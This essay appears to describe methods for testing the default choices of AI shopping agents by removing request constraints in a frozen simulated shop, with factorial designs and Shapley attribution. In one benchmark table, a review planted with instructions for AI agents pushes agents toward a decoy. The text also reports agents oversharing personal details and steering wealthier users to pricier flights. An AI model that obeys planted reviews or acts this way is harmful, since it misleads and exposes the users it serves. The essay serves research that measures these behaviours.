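Suppose a researcher applies the LHAW categories to the headphone shop, deleting "black" from the full request but still counting only the black pair as correct. The task would be benign if the agent bought black every time and divergent if it bought a mixture of colours. If the agent bought white every time, all its attempts would end the same way and satisfy the shortened request, so the researcher would discard the task as new and lose the experiment's clearest evidence of a default.

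Scoring against the original request makes sense for the questions these benchmarks address, because a user who forgets to mention a workplace rule may still suffer when an agent breaks it. Huang and colleagues score all their versions this way, which is why success fell to zero when they removed the constraints. The agents completed 77.5% of those tasks, slightly more than with the full request, but every completed run broke a rule that the request no longer contained.

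Researchers building a ladder can still use LHAW's guessability score to spot hints, since a constraint that an agent can recover from the page hasn't really been removed. Criticality is less useful, because it measures how likely the task is to fail without the constraint. A researcher who deleted only the critical constraints might never discover that an agent has a strong preference about colour.

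### Exact values, limits, directions and silence

So far, each constraint has been either present or absent, but a request can also be more or less precise about a single attribute. It can give an exact value, set a limit, indicate a direction or leave the attribute out.

The original headphone shop has too few prices to show the difference, because "$40" and "under $50" match the same pairs. Suppose it instead has eight price tiers, from $20 to $160 in steps of $20, with higher ratings at higher prices. With two fits, two colours and two brands in each tier, the shop sells 64 pairs.

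| Grade | Request | Products admitted | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | Buy headphones that cost $40 | 8 | 3 bits |
| Limit | Buy headphones under $50 | 16 | 2 bits |
| Direction | Buy cheap headphones | unclear | unclear |
| Silence | Buy headphones | 64 | 0 bits |

A limit excludes some products without ranking the rest. With a limit of $50, the agent can buy a pair for $20 or $40, and its choice is still informative. If it buys a $40 pair when the limit is $50 and a $100 pair when the limit is $110, it may be treating the limit as an amount to spend.

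"Cheap" indicates a low price but sets no cut-off. One person might accept a $60 pair as cheap and another might not, so the admissible set has no definite size. Researchers can still include the word on a ladder, but they should place it by its wording rather than invent a number of bits for it. "Cheapest" admits only the eight pairs at $20, so its specificity is 3 bits.

Agents may not treat these grades as stronger and weaker versions of the same instruction. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents recommended more expensive flights to wealthier users even when those users asked for the cheapest one. A numerical cap nearly removed this gap for most of the capable models.

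Changing the grade of one attribute without bringing in others can be difficult. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), an AI buyer shops for wireless headphones with an AI seller. At each of six levels of willingness to pay, from $50 to $500, the buyer receives either a budget in dollars or a description of the consumer with no dollar amount. One description is of someone early in a marketing career who wants good sound and wears headphones every day, in the office and while exercising. Such a description conveys a rough budget realistically and suits an experiment about what a seller can infer from a conversation, but on a ladder it would change several attributes at once. For example, a consumer who exercises in headphones might want an in-ear pair, whatever the price.

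A request can be more or less precise about colours and brands, even though they have no natural direction. "Black" could become "black or navy", then "a dark colour", and then be dropped. Each step should accept everything the previous step accepted, and more. Going from "black" to "not red" to no mention of colour would meet this condition, but using "a bright colour" as the middle step would not, because it excludes black.

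### Benchmarks with specific and vague requests

Some shopping benchmarks sort their requests by specificity, but this doesn't make the requests a ladder. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) has four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 product offers and 91 tasks. One specific task is to find all offers for the AMD Ryzen 9 5900X, a computer processor, while one vague task is to find compact keyboards that suit working remotely with a laptop.

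If an agent does worse on the keyboards, the reason might be the vague wording, but it might also be that the keyboards' descriptions are less consistent or that more keyboards fit the request. The vague group also includes requests for processors compatible with a given motherboard, which don't name the processor but do set a precise technical requirement.

The gap between specific and vague searches has also narrowed as models have improved, at least in F1 score, which rewards an agent for finding the right offers and penalises it for including wrong ones. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) ran WebMall tasks with four older models. Agents that browsed the shops' ordinary web pages had an average F1 score of 0.77 on specific searches and 0.63 on vague ones. Peeters and colleagues report that a similar browsing agent using GPT-5.4 scored about 0.77 on both,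 though it still returned exactly the right list more often for specific searches (65% of tasks) than for vague ones (55%). The benchmark can track this progress because every task, however vague, has a fixed list of correct offers. It therefore tests whether agents find what the researchers had in mind, not which product they prefer when several would do.

WebMall's searches for the cheapest product don't form a ladder with its other searches either. Steiner and colleagues describe them as unique tasks, not as versions of those searches with a price filter added.

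However, some of these tasks would be good starting points. One is to find the cheapest offer for a new Xbox console in white with at least 512 GB of storage. A researcher could put "new", "in white" and the storage requirement in separate slots and delete them by rule. The researcher would also have to remove "cheapest" from every version, because otherwise each request would have a single correct answer, leaving the agent no free choice, unless two offers tied on price.

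Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026) come closer to matched requests in *AgenticShop*. They took a product from a real user's purchase history and wrote three queries for it. One gives the exact product title, another describes its main features, and the third combines a brand with a type of product, such as "ILLY capsule coffee". In other scenarios, the user names only a type of product or makes no request at all.

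The three queries share a target, but they aren't successive rungs, because the brand query drops the features and adds a brand that the feature query may not contain. A change in the agent's choice could come from either difference. The three queries are also about groceries, while the broader requests, which name only a type of product, are about household goods, electronics and clothing.

Kim and colleagues report that the specificity of the query had little effect on how well the agents' suggestions suited the user. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the search agent, suggestions met 37.9% of the items on the user's checklist when the query gave the exact title, 36.4% when it described features and 35.0% when it gave the brand and type. But every agent also received a profile of the user's preferences, drawn from the same purchase history as the checklist, so it still had much of the information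 that a vague query left out.

The wording affected which products the agents found. SeeAct, an agent that operates a web browser, found a product of the right brand and type 88% of the time when the query gave the exact title, 48% when it gave the features and 28% when it gave the brand and type. The agents searched the live web, so prices and stock could also change between queries. To turn these queries into a ladder, a researcher would have to remove the profile or delete each preference from both the profile and the query.

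## How is the choice environment kept the same for every request?

Researchers can run every request in a copy of the shop that they control, with the same model and settings and no memory of earlier runs. Search is the hardest part to control, because an agent with a more specific request usually types a more specific query, so the shop shows it different products.

### What to freeze

| Part of the environment | What to keep the same |
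|---|---|
| Products | Names, descriptions, photos, prices, ratings, review counts and stock |
| Page | Layout, badges, advertisements, number of results and size of the browser window |
| Tools | The actions available, their names and descriptions, and the limit on steps |
| Instructions | The system prompt and any standing rules about the user |
| Model | Exact version, reasoning effort and sampling settings |
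| Memory | Past conversations, user profile, cookies and basket |

The number of search results is easy to overlook. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents deal with businesses on behalf of customers, varied how many businesses a search returned, and customers ended up worse off as the number rose. The decline was smallest with GPT-4o, whose customers lost 4.3% of their welfare when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

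The window size matters because some agents receive only the part of the page on screen, as in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. A smaller window could hide the bottom row of headphones from an agent that doesn't scroll. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a test of web agents on ten artificial sites, gives every agent a window of 1440 by 900 pixels and at most 50 turns.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts. Wadi and Ma found that a product's position affected the final choice mainly when effort was low. A researcher who raised the effort for the vaguer requests, perhaps because they seemed harder, would also change how much position matters.

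Sampling settings control how randomly a model picks each word. At a temperature of 0, a model should give the same answer to the same input, but researchers can't always set the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores temperature and two related settings. Even when researchers can set the temperature to 0, they may learn no more from 100 runs than from one if the page never changes.

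A hosted model can change while its name stays the same, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, so it is safer to interleave requests from different rungs than to finish one rung before starting the next.

### Why live shops are unsuitable

A live shop changes while the experiment is running. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists the agent's location, the time of day and temporary changes on the server among the things that can make two runs differ. *WebForge* (2026) cites a check of Mind2Web, a collection of tasks based on real websites, in which 12% of the sampled tasks had stopped working within a year. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that live sites may also block agents with CAPTCHAs. If long searches trigger more of these blocks than short ones, requests that lead to long searches will lose more runs.

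A replica of a website keeps prices, stock and advertisements fixed. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also kept the promotional badges on the same products in their replica. But *Emergence WebVoyager* notes that simulated websites offer fewer designs and kinds of interaction than real ones, and that saved copies of real sites limit where an agent can go.

Saved result lists solve a narrower problem. A commercial search service may return different results for the same query on two days because the web has changed or the company has updated its ranking. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), a test of research agents, recommends saving the service's raw responses and replaying them or, where that isn't possible, running all the agents within a short period. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces live search with a fixed collection of documents, although different queries still return different documents.

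A fresh browser session clears the cookies, basket and browsing history from the previous run. It doesn't clear any memory the AI company stores with the user's account, so the researcher has to switch memory off or use a new account.

### How the request changes what the agent sees

A controlled shop may not be enough to keep the choice environment the same. On the replica sites of Gebreegziabher and colleagues, a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each product from 0 to 100 for how well it satisfied the agent's search query, and the site sorted the results by score. The site saved each ranking and reused it whenever an agent sent the same query again, but a different query could produce a different ranking.

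This kept the order stable for agents that typed the same words. But in one headphone task, GPT-4o, which had a preference to follow, searched for "discount headphones". An agent that searched for "headphones" would have received a separate ranking. If the two agents then bought different pairs, the instruction might have changed how they compared products, or only which products came first.

The scoring prompt also listed price, value and signs of quality as factors for GPT-4o-mini to consider, so the recommender may have ranked good-value headphones first before the agent made any decision.

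The leak can make an agent appear to have a default when it has none. Suppose the headphone shop displays only four results per search, and an agent with no colour preference never looks beyond them. With the full request, the agent searches for "black over-ear Lorvane headphones 4.5 stars" and buys the right pair every time. When the researcher deletes "black" from the request, the agent drops the word from its query, and the white pair now comes first and the black pair fifth. The agent buys white in all 100 runs without ever seeing the black pair, and the researcher concludes that white is its default.

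An experiment on what users get when they leave out the colour should let the search results change with the request, as they would in a real shop. But to find out which colour the agent picks when it can see both, the experimenter has to keep the displayed options the same for every request.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to show every option on one page and remove the search box. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* does this with eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot of the whole grid, and there are no separate product pages, so it never has to search, scroll or click. The 16 headphones would fit in a slightly larger grid. This gives the cleanest comparison, but it leaves out most of the shopping process. An agent that would normally stop after three products sees all 16, so the experiment can't show whether a vaguer request leads to a shorter search.

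Another option is to keep the search box but return the same list for every query. The agent can still type, scroll and open products, but the results may mislead it. An agent that searches for "black headphones" and gets eight white pairs may try again, or assume that the shop has few black ones. It may also treat the first result as the best match, even though the order doesn't depend on the query. These problems are worse for the specific requests, because the list fits their queries least well. Showing all the stock after every search would look less strange in a small shop than in a large one.

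The third remedy leaves search unchanged and records every product the agent saw. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) used such records to study whether agents favour particular websites. Twelve models wrote their own queries for 4,822 requests about products, accommodation and research papers, and received up to ten live results per query. A language model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing which site the result came from. It agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with each other.

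The researchers then compared results from the same list that met the same requirements. All 12 models favoured Walmart, for example, and half avoided Expedia. Sometimes a result from a favoured site met one requirement fewer than a result from a disfavoured site. When the agent selected only one of the two, it selected the worse result 68% of the time in the median case, compared with 2% when the worse result came from the disfavoured site.

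Logging is the most realistic option, but it is harder to use for a ladder because a ladder compares choices across requests whose lists may differ. Song and colleagues compared products within one list. A researcher could keep only the runs in which the agent saw both the black and the white pair. Under a vague request, though, those may be the runs in which the agent searched thoroughly, and a thorough agent may choose differently from a hasty one. The log also can't show what the agent would have done with a product it never saw.

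Replaying a saved list avoids much of this trouble. Song and colleagues saved the lists from their searches and showed them to the agents again, first with the websites' names and addresses hidden and then with them restored. The products stayed the same, so the change in the agents' choices came from the names and addresses. For a ladder, a researcher could save the results of a real search for "headphones" and show that list with every request. The list has to include the pair that satisfies the full request. A list from the most specific query would work poorly because it might contain only black pairs, leaving the agent no choice of colour once the request stopped specifying one.

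### Product order

Everything is frozen except the order of the products, because a single fixed order would affect the vague requests much more than the specific ones.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested the effect of order with pairs of software tools. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-5.4-nano picked the first tool in about 86% of trials. When one tool didn't cover the region or language the task needed, order made no difference. Order mattered most when the model had no other basis for choosing, and a ladder creates that situation as it removes constraints.

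If the order were fixed, an agent that buys the first suitable pair would seem to prefer the pairs at the top of the page more strongly as the request got vaguer.

Models favour different positions, so putting the important products in a supposedly neutral one doesn't stop position from affecting the choice. In Wang's exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two equivalent tools only 21% of the time. In the eight-product grid of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Position also affected choices when the agents received a plain ranked list of product data instead of a page.

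A researcher can shuffle the products at random for each run or balance the orders deliberately. Song and colleagues rotated each list, moving every result along by one place and the last result to the front, until every result had appeared once in every position. With 16 headphones, this takes 16 orders. However, each product nearly always follows the same neighbour, so the black pair might benefit from the contrast if its neighbour were much worse. Starting from six random orders and rotating each through all 16 positions gives 96 pages with more varied neighbours.

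The same 96 pages should then appear with every request. The agent sees page 17 once with the full request, once without "black", and so on down the ladder. If its choice on page 17 changes when "black" is removed, the order of the products can't be the reason. If each request had its own random orders, white pairs might by chance come first slightly more often for one request than for another.

Balancing doesn't remove the effect of position from the agent's decisions. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much extra an agent would pay for a product with a phrase such as "Only a few left in stock". They showed the agent two otherwise matched products, put the phrase on each one equally often and placed the product with the phrase first in half of the trials. They describe the results as averages over a balanced set of orders, not as preferences free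 of position. An agent that always picks the first of two products will pick each one half the time, which looks like indifference. In the headphone shop, such an agent would buy black headphones in half of its unguided runs and Lorvane headphones in half. Recording the position of each product it buys would reveal the habit.

### Options that make a choice informative

The cheaper headphones in the invented shop have lower ratings, so that choosing by price and choosing by rating lead to different purchases. A constant environment is of little use if different habits lead to the same purchase.

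*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) also gives each option a role. The benchmark tests agents that book and buy things through a platform with its own interests. In each of its 192 situations, the agent has six options, and the user has told it to take the cheapest one that meets their single requirement.

| Option | How it differs | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | Has the lowest price but fails the requirement | The agent missed the requirement or put price first |
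| Correct | Is the cheapest that meets the requirement | The agent followed the instructions |
| Decoy | Meets the requirement, costs 10–25% more and has the highest rating | The agent paid extra for the rating |
| Extra feature | Is the only one that also meets a second requirement, which the user hasn't mentioned | The agent paid for something nobody requested |
| Two fillers | Fail the requirement and aren't the cheapest | The agent made a mistake |

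In one hotel search, the user needs a room within a mile of the city centre. The cheapest hotel costs $368 but is too far away, the correct one costs $418, and the decoy costs $494 and has a rating of 4.9. Across 17 open-weight models, agents in the unaltered situations booked the cheapest, unsuitable option 14% of the time, the decoy 11% and the option with the extra feature 9%. A score that counted only correct bookings would have combined these errors into one failure rate.

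Each situation also has nine variants. An automated test checks that every variant differs from the control, the unaltered situation, in only one component. The system prompt is identical in all of them. To succeed, the agent must make the right booking, avoid sharing personal details unnecessarily, respect the user's limits on spending and consent, and report accurately to the user.

| What the variant changes | Main effect, from control to variant | Change in success (points) |
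|---|---|---|
| Adds an outdated preference to the agent's memory | Bookings that broke the current requirement: 19% to 21% | 0 |
| Makes the user undecided and willing to answer a question | Agents asked in only 46% of runs | −4 |
| Moves the decoy to the top with a sponsored label | Decoy bookings: 11% to 12% | 0 |
| Adds a scarcity banner and countdown to the decoy | Decoy bookings: 11% to 14% | −1 |
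| Selects a paid extra in advance | Unwanted extras: 0% to 11.3% | 0 |
| Adds two unnecessary fields to the form | Runs that shared an unnecessary detail: 2.4% to 58% | −14 |
| Adds a review with instructions for AI agents | Decoy bookings, when the review promoted the decoy: 12% to 33% | −8 |
| Has the user add the second requirement midway | Bookings of the option that meets both: 9% to 54% | +10 |
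| Has the user repeat the first requirement midway | Bookings of the cheapest, unsuitable option: 14% to 4% | +2 |

The variant where the user adds a requirement is the closest to a step on a ladder. Agents did better with the extra requirement, but it also left only one suitable option, and decoy bookings fell to 1.6%. Repeating the old requirement raised success by just two points, so Liu attributes the gain to the narrower choice rather than to skill at following updates. The lower steps of a ladder usually leave more suitable options, so a higher rate of correct purchases near the top doesn't show that the agent understands long requests better.

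One component can also contain more than one change. The sponsored variant, for example, both moves the decoy and labels it, so it can't separate the effect of position from that of the label. The combined effect was small, whereas Li and colleagues found that similar marketplace practices had a large effect. Liu suggests several reasons, including the user's instruction to take the cheapest suitable option, which gives the agent a rule to fall back on.

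A ladder's system prompt should omit that instruction. If it were included, only the eight $40 pairs would satisfy "Buy headphones", and the agent would have no choice of tier on any rung that didn't mention the rating.

The headphone shop already has options that play some of these roles. When the request is "Buy black headphones", the eight white pairs are fillers, and buying one is a mistake. Buying a $40 black pair suggests different priorities from buying a $90 black pair. If the white pairs had more reviews, an agent that follows review counts would seem to prefer white, so pairs that differ only in colour need the same number of reviews.

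Every listing should also include every attribute. In about half of Liu's situations, the agent has to open a details page to learn whether an option meets the requirement. On a ladder, the request could then affect what the agent learns, because an agent told to buy black headphones might open more pages than one told to buy any headphones. Agents may also guess at missing attributes. Song and colleagues noticed that when a product had no price, agents sometimes assumed that a favoured shop would be cheap. Giving both products the same suitable price made all five models they tested less likely to pick the one from the favoured shop, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

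### Checking that nothing changed

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and files with even a small difference almost certainly have different ones. Researchers can use hashes to check the environment after the runs:

1. Save every page, tool description and system prompt exactly as the agent received it.
2. Remove details that change harmlessly, such as timestamps and session numbers.
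3. Calculate a hash for each saved file.
4. Compare the hashes across requests, so that page 17 with the full request is checked against page 17 with each of the others.
5. Open any files whose hashes differ and find the difference.

The first step matters because two pages can differ even when the settings used to build them have the same hash. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) found this problem in a method that rebuilds an earlier state of an environment by repeating the steps that led to it. Two runs with the same hash of steps can still end up in different states. In the headphone shop, two runs could load the same settings for page 17 but show different pages because one pair sold out between the runs.

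The second step prevents some false alarms. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a system for creating practice tasks for agents, removes timestamps and temporary identifiers that don't affect the task before it compares environments. Other false alarms will remain. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), an agent compared four pairs of image files, and the hashes differed for every pair. Two of the pairs matched pixel for pixel, while the other two differed in about 10,000 pixels each.

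If the difference is a price, a badge or a missing product, the researcher should correct the page and run it again with every request. Replacing only the faulty run would put more time between the new run and the runs it is compared with.

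## How is a change in choice credited to one missing attribute?

Researchers credit a change in choice to one attribute by comparing two requests that differ only in whether they constrain that attribute. But deleting the same constraint can change most purchases under one request and none under another, depending on what else the request includes. With four or five constraints, testing every combination is therefore usually worth the extra runs.

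### Five designs

Suppose a full request has n constraints, and S is any subset of them. Let Y(S) be the share of runs with a particular outcome, such as the purchase of a $90 pair, when the request contains only the constraints in S. The effect of constraint i is a difference between two values of Y, or an average of several such differences.

| Design | Requests for n constraints | Requests for four | Effect of constraint i |
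|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative ladder | n + 1 | 5 | Y(S with i) − Y(S), where S is what remains on the ladder after i goes |
| Leave-one-out removal | n + 1 | 5 | Y(all constraints) − Y(all except i) |
| Add-one-in | n + 1 | 5 | Y(i alone) − Y(no constraints) |
| Every combination | 2ⁿ | 16 | Average of Y(S with i) − Y(S) over every S that lacks i |
| Balanced half of the combinations | 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 8 | Mean Y of the requests with i − mean Y of those without i |

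A cumulative ladder deletes constraints one after another without restoring any. Leave-one-out removal starts each deletion from the full request, and add-one-in starts each addition from the bare goal. Psychotherapy researchers use similar designs, called dismantling and additive designs, to find out which parts of a treatment work.

The fourth design is a full factorial. Ji and colleagues used one to give coding agents 32 versions of each task. The fifth, a fractional factorial, uses a subset of the combinations, chosen so that each constraint appears in half of the requests.

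Slots make all five designs easy to write. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) builds prompts from a series of slots, each with one or more possible texts, and runs every combination.

### One agent, five answers

Suppose a researcher wants to know why an agent buys $90 headphones, and suspects two parts of the request. Constraint R is "at least 4.5 stars", which only the $90 pairs satisfy. Constraint U is "for daily studio work". U doesn't strictly rule out any product, but it may suggest that the user needs a better pair. The agent receives each of the four possible requests many times:

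| Request | Share of runs buying a $90 pair |
|---|---|
| Buy headphones for daily studio work with at least 4.5 stars | 100% |
| Buy headphones with at least 4.5 stars | 100% |
| Buy headphones for daily studio work | 90% |
| Buy headphones | 30% |

Removing both constraints lowers the share by 70 percentage points. How much of that each constraint receives depends on the method:

| Method | Credit to R | Credit to U | Total |
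|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out removal | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Add-one-in | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| Ladder that removes R first | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Ladder that removes U first | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Average of the two ladders | 40 | 30 | 70 |

A researcher who used only leave-one-out removal would conclude that neither constraint matters much. With add-one-in, both would seem to matter a lot, and their effects would add up to almost twice the actual change.

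Both ladders account for exactly 70 points, but they divide the points differently between the rating (R) and the studio work (U). A researcher who removed R first would report that the studio work matters six times as much as the rating, while one who removed U first would report that the studio work doesn't matter at all. Both would have measured correctly, using the same agent in the same shop. Their results differ because deleting R lowers the result by 10 points when U is still in the request and by 70 when U has already been removed.

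A single cumulative ladder therefore confounds an attribute's effect with its place in the order. It tests each constraint alongside only one set of other constraints, and more runs make that measurement more precise without removing the confound.

Running a second ladder in the reverse order helps. With two constraints, the two ladders together cover every combination. With four, they share their least and most specific requests, so they need eight requests in total. A researcher could also run four ladders, rotating the order so that each constraint appears in each position once. Those ladders use 14 of the 16 possible requests, so it makes more sense to run all 16.

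### Masking and interaction

Leave-one-out removal gave U no credit because R masks its effect. The rating rules out every $40 pair, so the agent has to buy a $90 pair whether or not the request mentions studio work. U can affect the choice only after R is removed.

Masking is one kind of interaction, which means that the effect of one constraint depends on whether another is present. For two constraints, the size of the interaction is:

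Y(R and U) − Y(R) − Y(U) + Y(neither) = 100 − 100 − 90 + 30 = −60 points

This is the effect of U when R is present (0 points) minus its effect when R is absent (60 points). The effect of R when U is present (10 points) minus its effect when U is absent (70 points) is also −60. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, define interactions this way. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, divide the difference by two, which would give −30, so researchers need to check which definition each study uses before comparing results.

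An interaction can also be positive. An agent might buy a $90 pair only when the request mentions both studio work and a long commute, perhaps because neither alone seems reason enough to spend more. Adding either detail to the bare goal would then have no effect, while deleting either from the full request would have a large one.

*TracLLM* (2025), a method for tracing a model's output to passages in its input, treats two situations as games. In an existence game, any one of several passages is enough to produce the output. In a unanimity game, the output requires all of them. Leave-one-out removal gives the passages no credit in an existence game, and add-one-in gives them none in a unanimity game. Averaging each passage's contribution over every order of adding the passages gives each relevant passage some credit in both games, because it comes first among the relevant passages in some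 orders and last in others.

Masking can occur without the agent combining the two constraints in any special way. If their separate effects added up, the share of runs for the request with both would be 30 + 70 + 60 = 160%. The share cannot exceed 100%, so the two single-constraint results already imply an interaction of at least 60 points in size. This makes interactions hard to interpret when the individual constraints already push the share close to 0% or 100%.

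*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* found something similar among product attributes. When two products had equal ratings, price became the main difference between them, and some models chose almost entirely by price. Two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, responded only weakly to ratings because they had strong position biases that a better rating couldn't overcome. A researcher who tested only the effect of ratings on those two might have concluded that quality doesn't affect their choices. The price cap that Priyanshu and colleagues added to flight requests may also have masked the effect of the user's wealth, which nearly disappeared when the cap was added.

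Counting admissible sets before the experiment reveals some masking, as it did for "over $50" and the rating. Here it shows that U can't affect the tier while R is present, unless the agent makes a mistake. But counting can't show that U would matter without R, because U doesn't exclude any products. The researcher has to delete R and U together to find that out.

### Do parts of a prompt interact in practice?

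Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested 27 versions of a coding prompt, covering every combination of three additions: an output format (none, JSON or XML), a role for the model (none, developer or senior developer) and a claim of urgency (none, moderate or extreme). Five OpenAI models attempted 164 Python problems with each version.

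GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with the plain prompt. The researchers used the separate effect of each addition to predict that it would solve 85.4% with JSON, the senior role and moderate urgency together. It solved 73.2%, which is 12.2 points below the prediction. It fell short on all eight combinations of three additions, by 7.6 points on average. GPT-4o fell short by 4.2 points on average, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better than predicted.

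These figures are less reliable than they look, because every prediction depends heavily on the score for the plain prompt. Each prediction is the plain score plus three separate effects, each measured as a difference from the plain score. It therefore equals the sum of the three single-addition scores minus twice the plain score. If GPT-4o-mini had solved five more problems with the plain prompt, all eight predictions would have been about 6 points lower, and the average shortfall would have shrunk from 7.6 points to about 1.5. A difference of five problems is quite possible, since the model gave only one answer per problem in each condition. The eight shortfalls are also not independent, because they were all calculated from the same plain score.

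Jadhav and colleagues call the shortfall a three-way interaction, but it also includes any interactions between pairs. JSON might clash with the role regardless of urgency. Their 27 versions include the pairs, so someone with the data could separate the pairwise interactions from the three-way one. The researchers left the model o3-mini out of this analysis because the separate effects were so large that their sum reached the ceiling, as in the headphone case.

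In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to an agent's prompt: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The memory addition told the agent to keep track of the facts it had gathered. With Llama-3.1-8B, on questions that require facts from several documents, adding memory to the bare prompt raised the score by 2.8 points out of 100, but adding it to the other four additions lowered the score by 4.4 points. Memory would therefore appear helpful under add-one-in but harmful under leave-one-out removal. It lowered the score for 13 of the 16 prompts it could be added to.

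Some of this was probably noise, because the 32 scores come from a single run of 100 questions. In that run, adding memory to tool use lowered the score by 10.4 points. When Liu repeated the comparison ten times with different random seeds, the average loss was only 0.6 points.

Liu also found that a model giving each addition one fixed effect predicted the scores of held-out prompts better than a model with an extra term for each pair. This is only weak evidence that the four smaller effects don't depend on one another. Whether the prompt included tool use accounts for about 86% of the variation among the 32 scores, so almost any model that includes tool use will fit well. Lauziere and colleagues' regression, which did include pairs, explained between 72% and 77% of the variation on arithmetic tasks.

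### Averaging over every order

The average of the two ladders, 40 points for R and 30 for U, is known as the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley. It was originally a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. For a request, the researcher imagines adding the constraints to the bare goal in every possible order, notes how much each one changes the outcome when it arrives, and averages the changes. The formula for constraint i is:

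φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ Y(S with i) − Y(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that lacks i, and |S| is the number of constraints in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the constraints in S come before i. Four constraints have 24 possible orders, but the calculation needs only the 16 requests, because each request appears in several orders.

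Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full request and the bare goal. In *More Is Not Always Better*, the five values sum to 16.4 points, which matches the 16.3-point difference between the full and bare prompts apart from rounding. The value for tool use is 17.7 points, and the value for planning is −2.9.

The credits sum correctly only if the researcher uses one result for each request. If the researcher reran "Buy headphones for daily studio work" every time it came up in an ordering of the attributes, the share might be 88% once and 92% the next time. *llmSHAP* (2025), a study of Shapley values for language models, recommends storing one result per combination if the values must add up, but warns that this can make the model look less random than it is. In a ladder experiment, the researcher can run each request 100 times, calculate its share once, use that share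 throughout, and account for the remaining randomness in the margin of error.

The Shapley value equals the average effect from the full factorial when there are two constraints, but the two usually differ when there are more. With four constraints, the full factorial average weights all eight sets that a constraint could join equally. The Shapley value gives a quarter of the weight each to the bare goal and to the set of the other three constraints, and splits the remaining half among the six sets in between. Neither weighting is more correct, but a report should specify which one it uses.

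An average over orders can also hide the most important result. The agent in the headphone case and a second, invented agent have identical Shapley values:

| Request contains | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| R and U | 100% | 100% |
| R only | 100% | 70% |
| U only | 90% | 60% |
| Neither | 30% | 30% |
| Shapley value of R | 40 | 40 |
| Shapley value of U | 30 | 30 |

When the request contains only the rating, in 30% of runs the second agent buys a pair that doesn't meet it. The averages don't show this serious fault. They also don't show how often each agent buys a $90 pair for a user who mentions only studio work, which is 90% of runs for the first agent and 60% for the second. Researchers should therefore publish the share for every request and treat the Shapley values as a summary.

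### Choosing the weights

Hainmueller and colleagues faced the same averaging problem in conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options with randomly varied attributes. In one experiment, 311 people chose between imaginary presidential candidates who differed in age, religion, income and five other attributes. The effect of income might depend on the candidate's other attributes, so the researchers averaged the effect over those attributes and called the result the average marginal component effect.

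A conjoint experiment changes the options while a ladder changes the request, but the average effect works the same way. Its size depends on how often the other attributes take each value, which the researcher can choose. If one shopper in ten states a minimum rating, mentioning studio work raises the share of $90 purchases by 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 54 points on average. If nine in ten do, the effect is only 6 points, even though the agent behaves the same way in both populations.

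A researcher can therefore make an effect look larger or smaller by choosing the weights. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend stating the weights, justifying them and giving every combination equal weight unless there is a strong reason not to. For a ladder, data on which details real shoppers mention would be a good reason to use unequal weights.

Their experiment also shows how to estimate the effect of each attribute when there are too many combinations to test. The eight attributes allowed 186,624 candidates, and the participants rated only 3,466. Because the researchers drew each attribute randomly and independently, they could estimate its effect by comparing the average result for candidates who had it with the average for those who didn't. A ladder with ten constraints has 1,024 possible requests. A researcher could toss a coin before every run to decide whether to include each constraint,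 and after 2,000 runs would have about 1,000 with each constraint and 1,000 without it. For any pair of constraints, each of the four combinations would have about 500 runs.

Researchers have also begun to run conjoint experiments on language models. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) estimates average marginal component effects for models that answer in place of the participants in published studies. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025), each model made 14 choices in a single conversation, with its earlier answers in context, because the human participants had made all 14 in one session. A ladder needs a new conversation for every run.

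### When deleting the colour changes the brand

Deleting a constraint on one attribute can change the value the agent picks for another. This is spill-over. In the headphone shop, suppose the agent receives "Buy black over-ear headphones with at least 4.5 stars" 100 times, and then the same request without "black" 100 times:

| $90 over-ear pair | Purchases with "black" | Purchases without "black" |
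|---|---|---|
| Black Lorvane | 80 | 24 |
| Black Tesbrik | 20 | 6 |
| White Lorvane | 0 | 0 |
| White Tesbrik | 0 | 70 |

Neither request mentions a brand, yet Lorvane's share falls from 80% to 24% when the request no longer specifies a colour. A researcher who looked only at brands might think the agent preferred Lorvane for people who want black headphones. One who recorded only the price would see no change, since every pair in the table costs $90.

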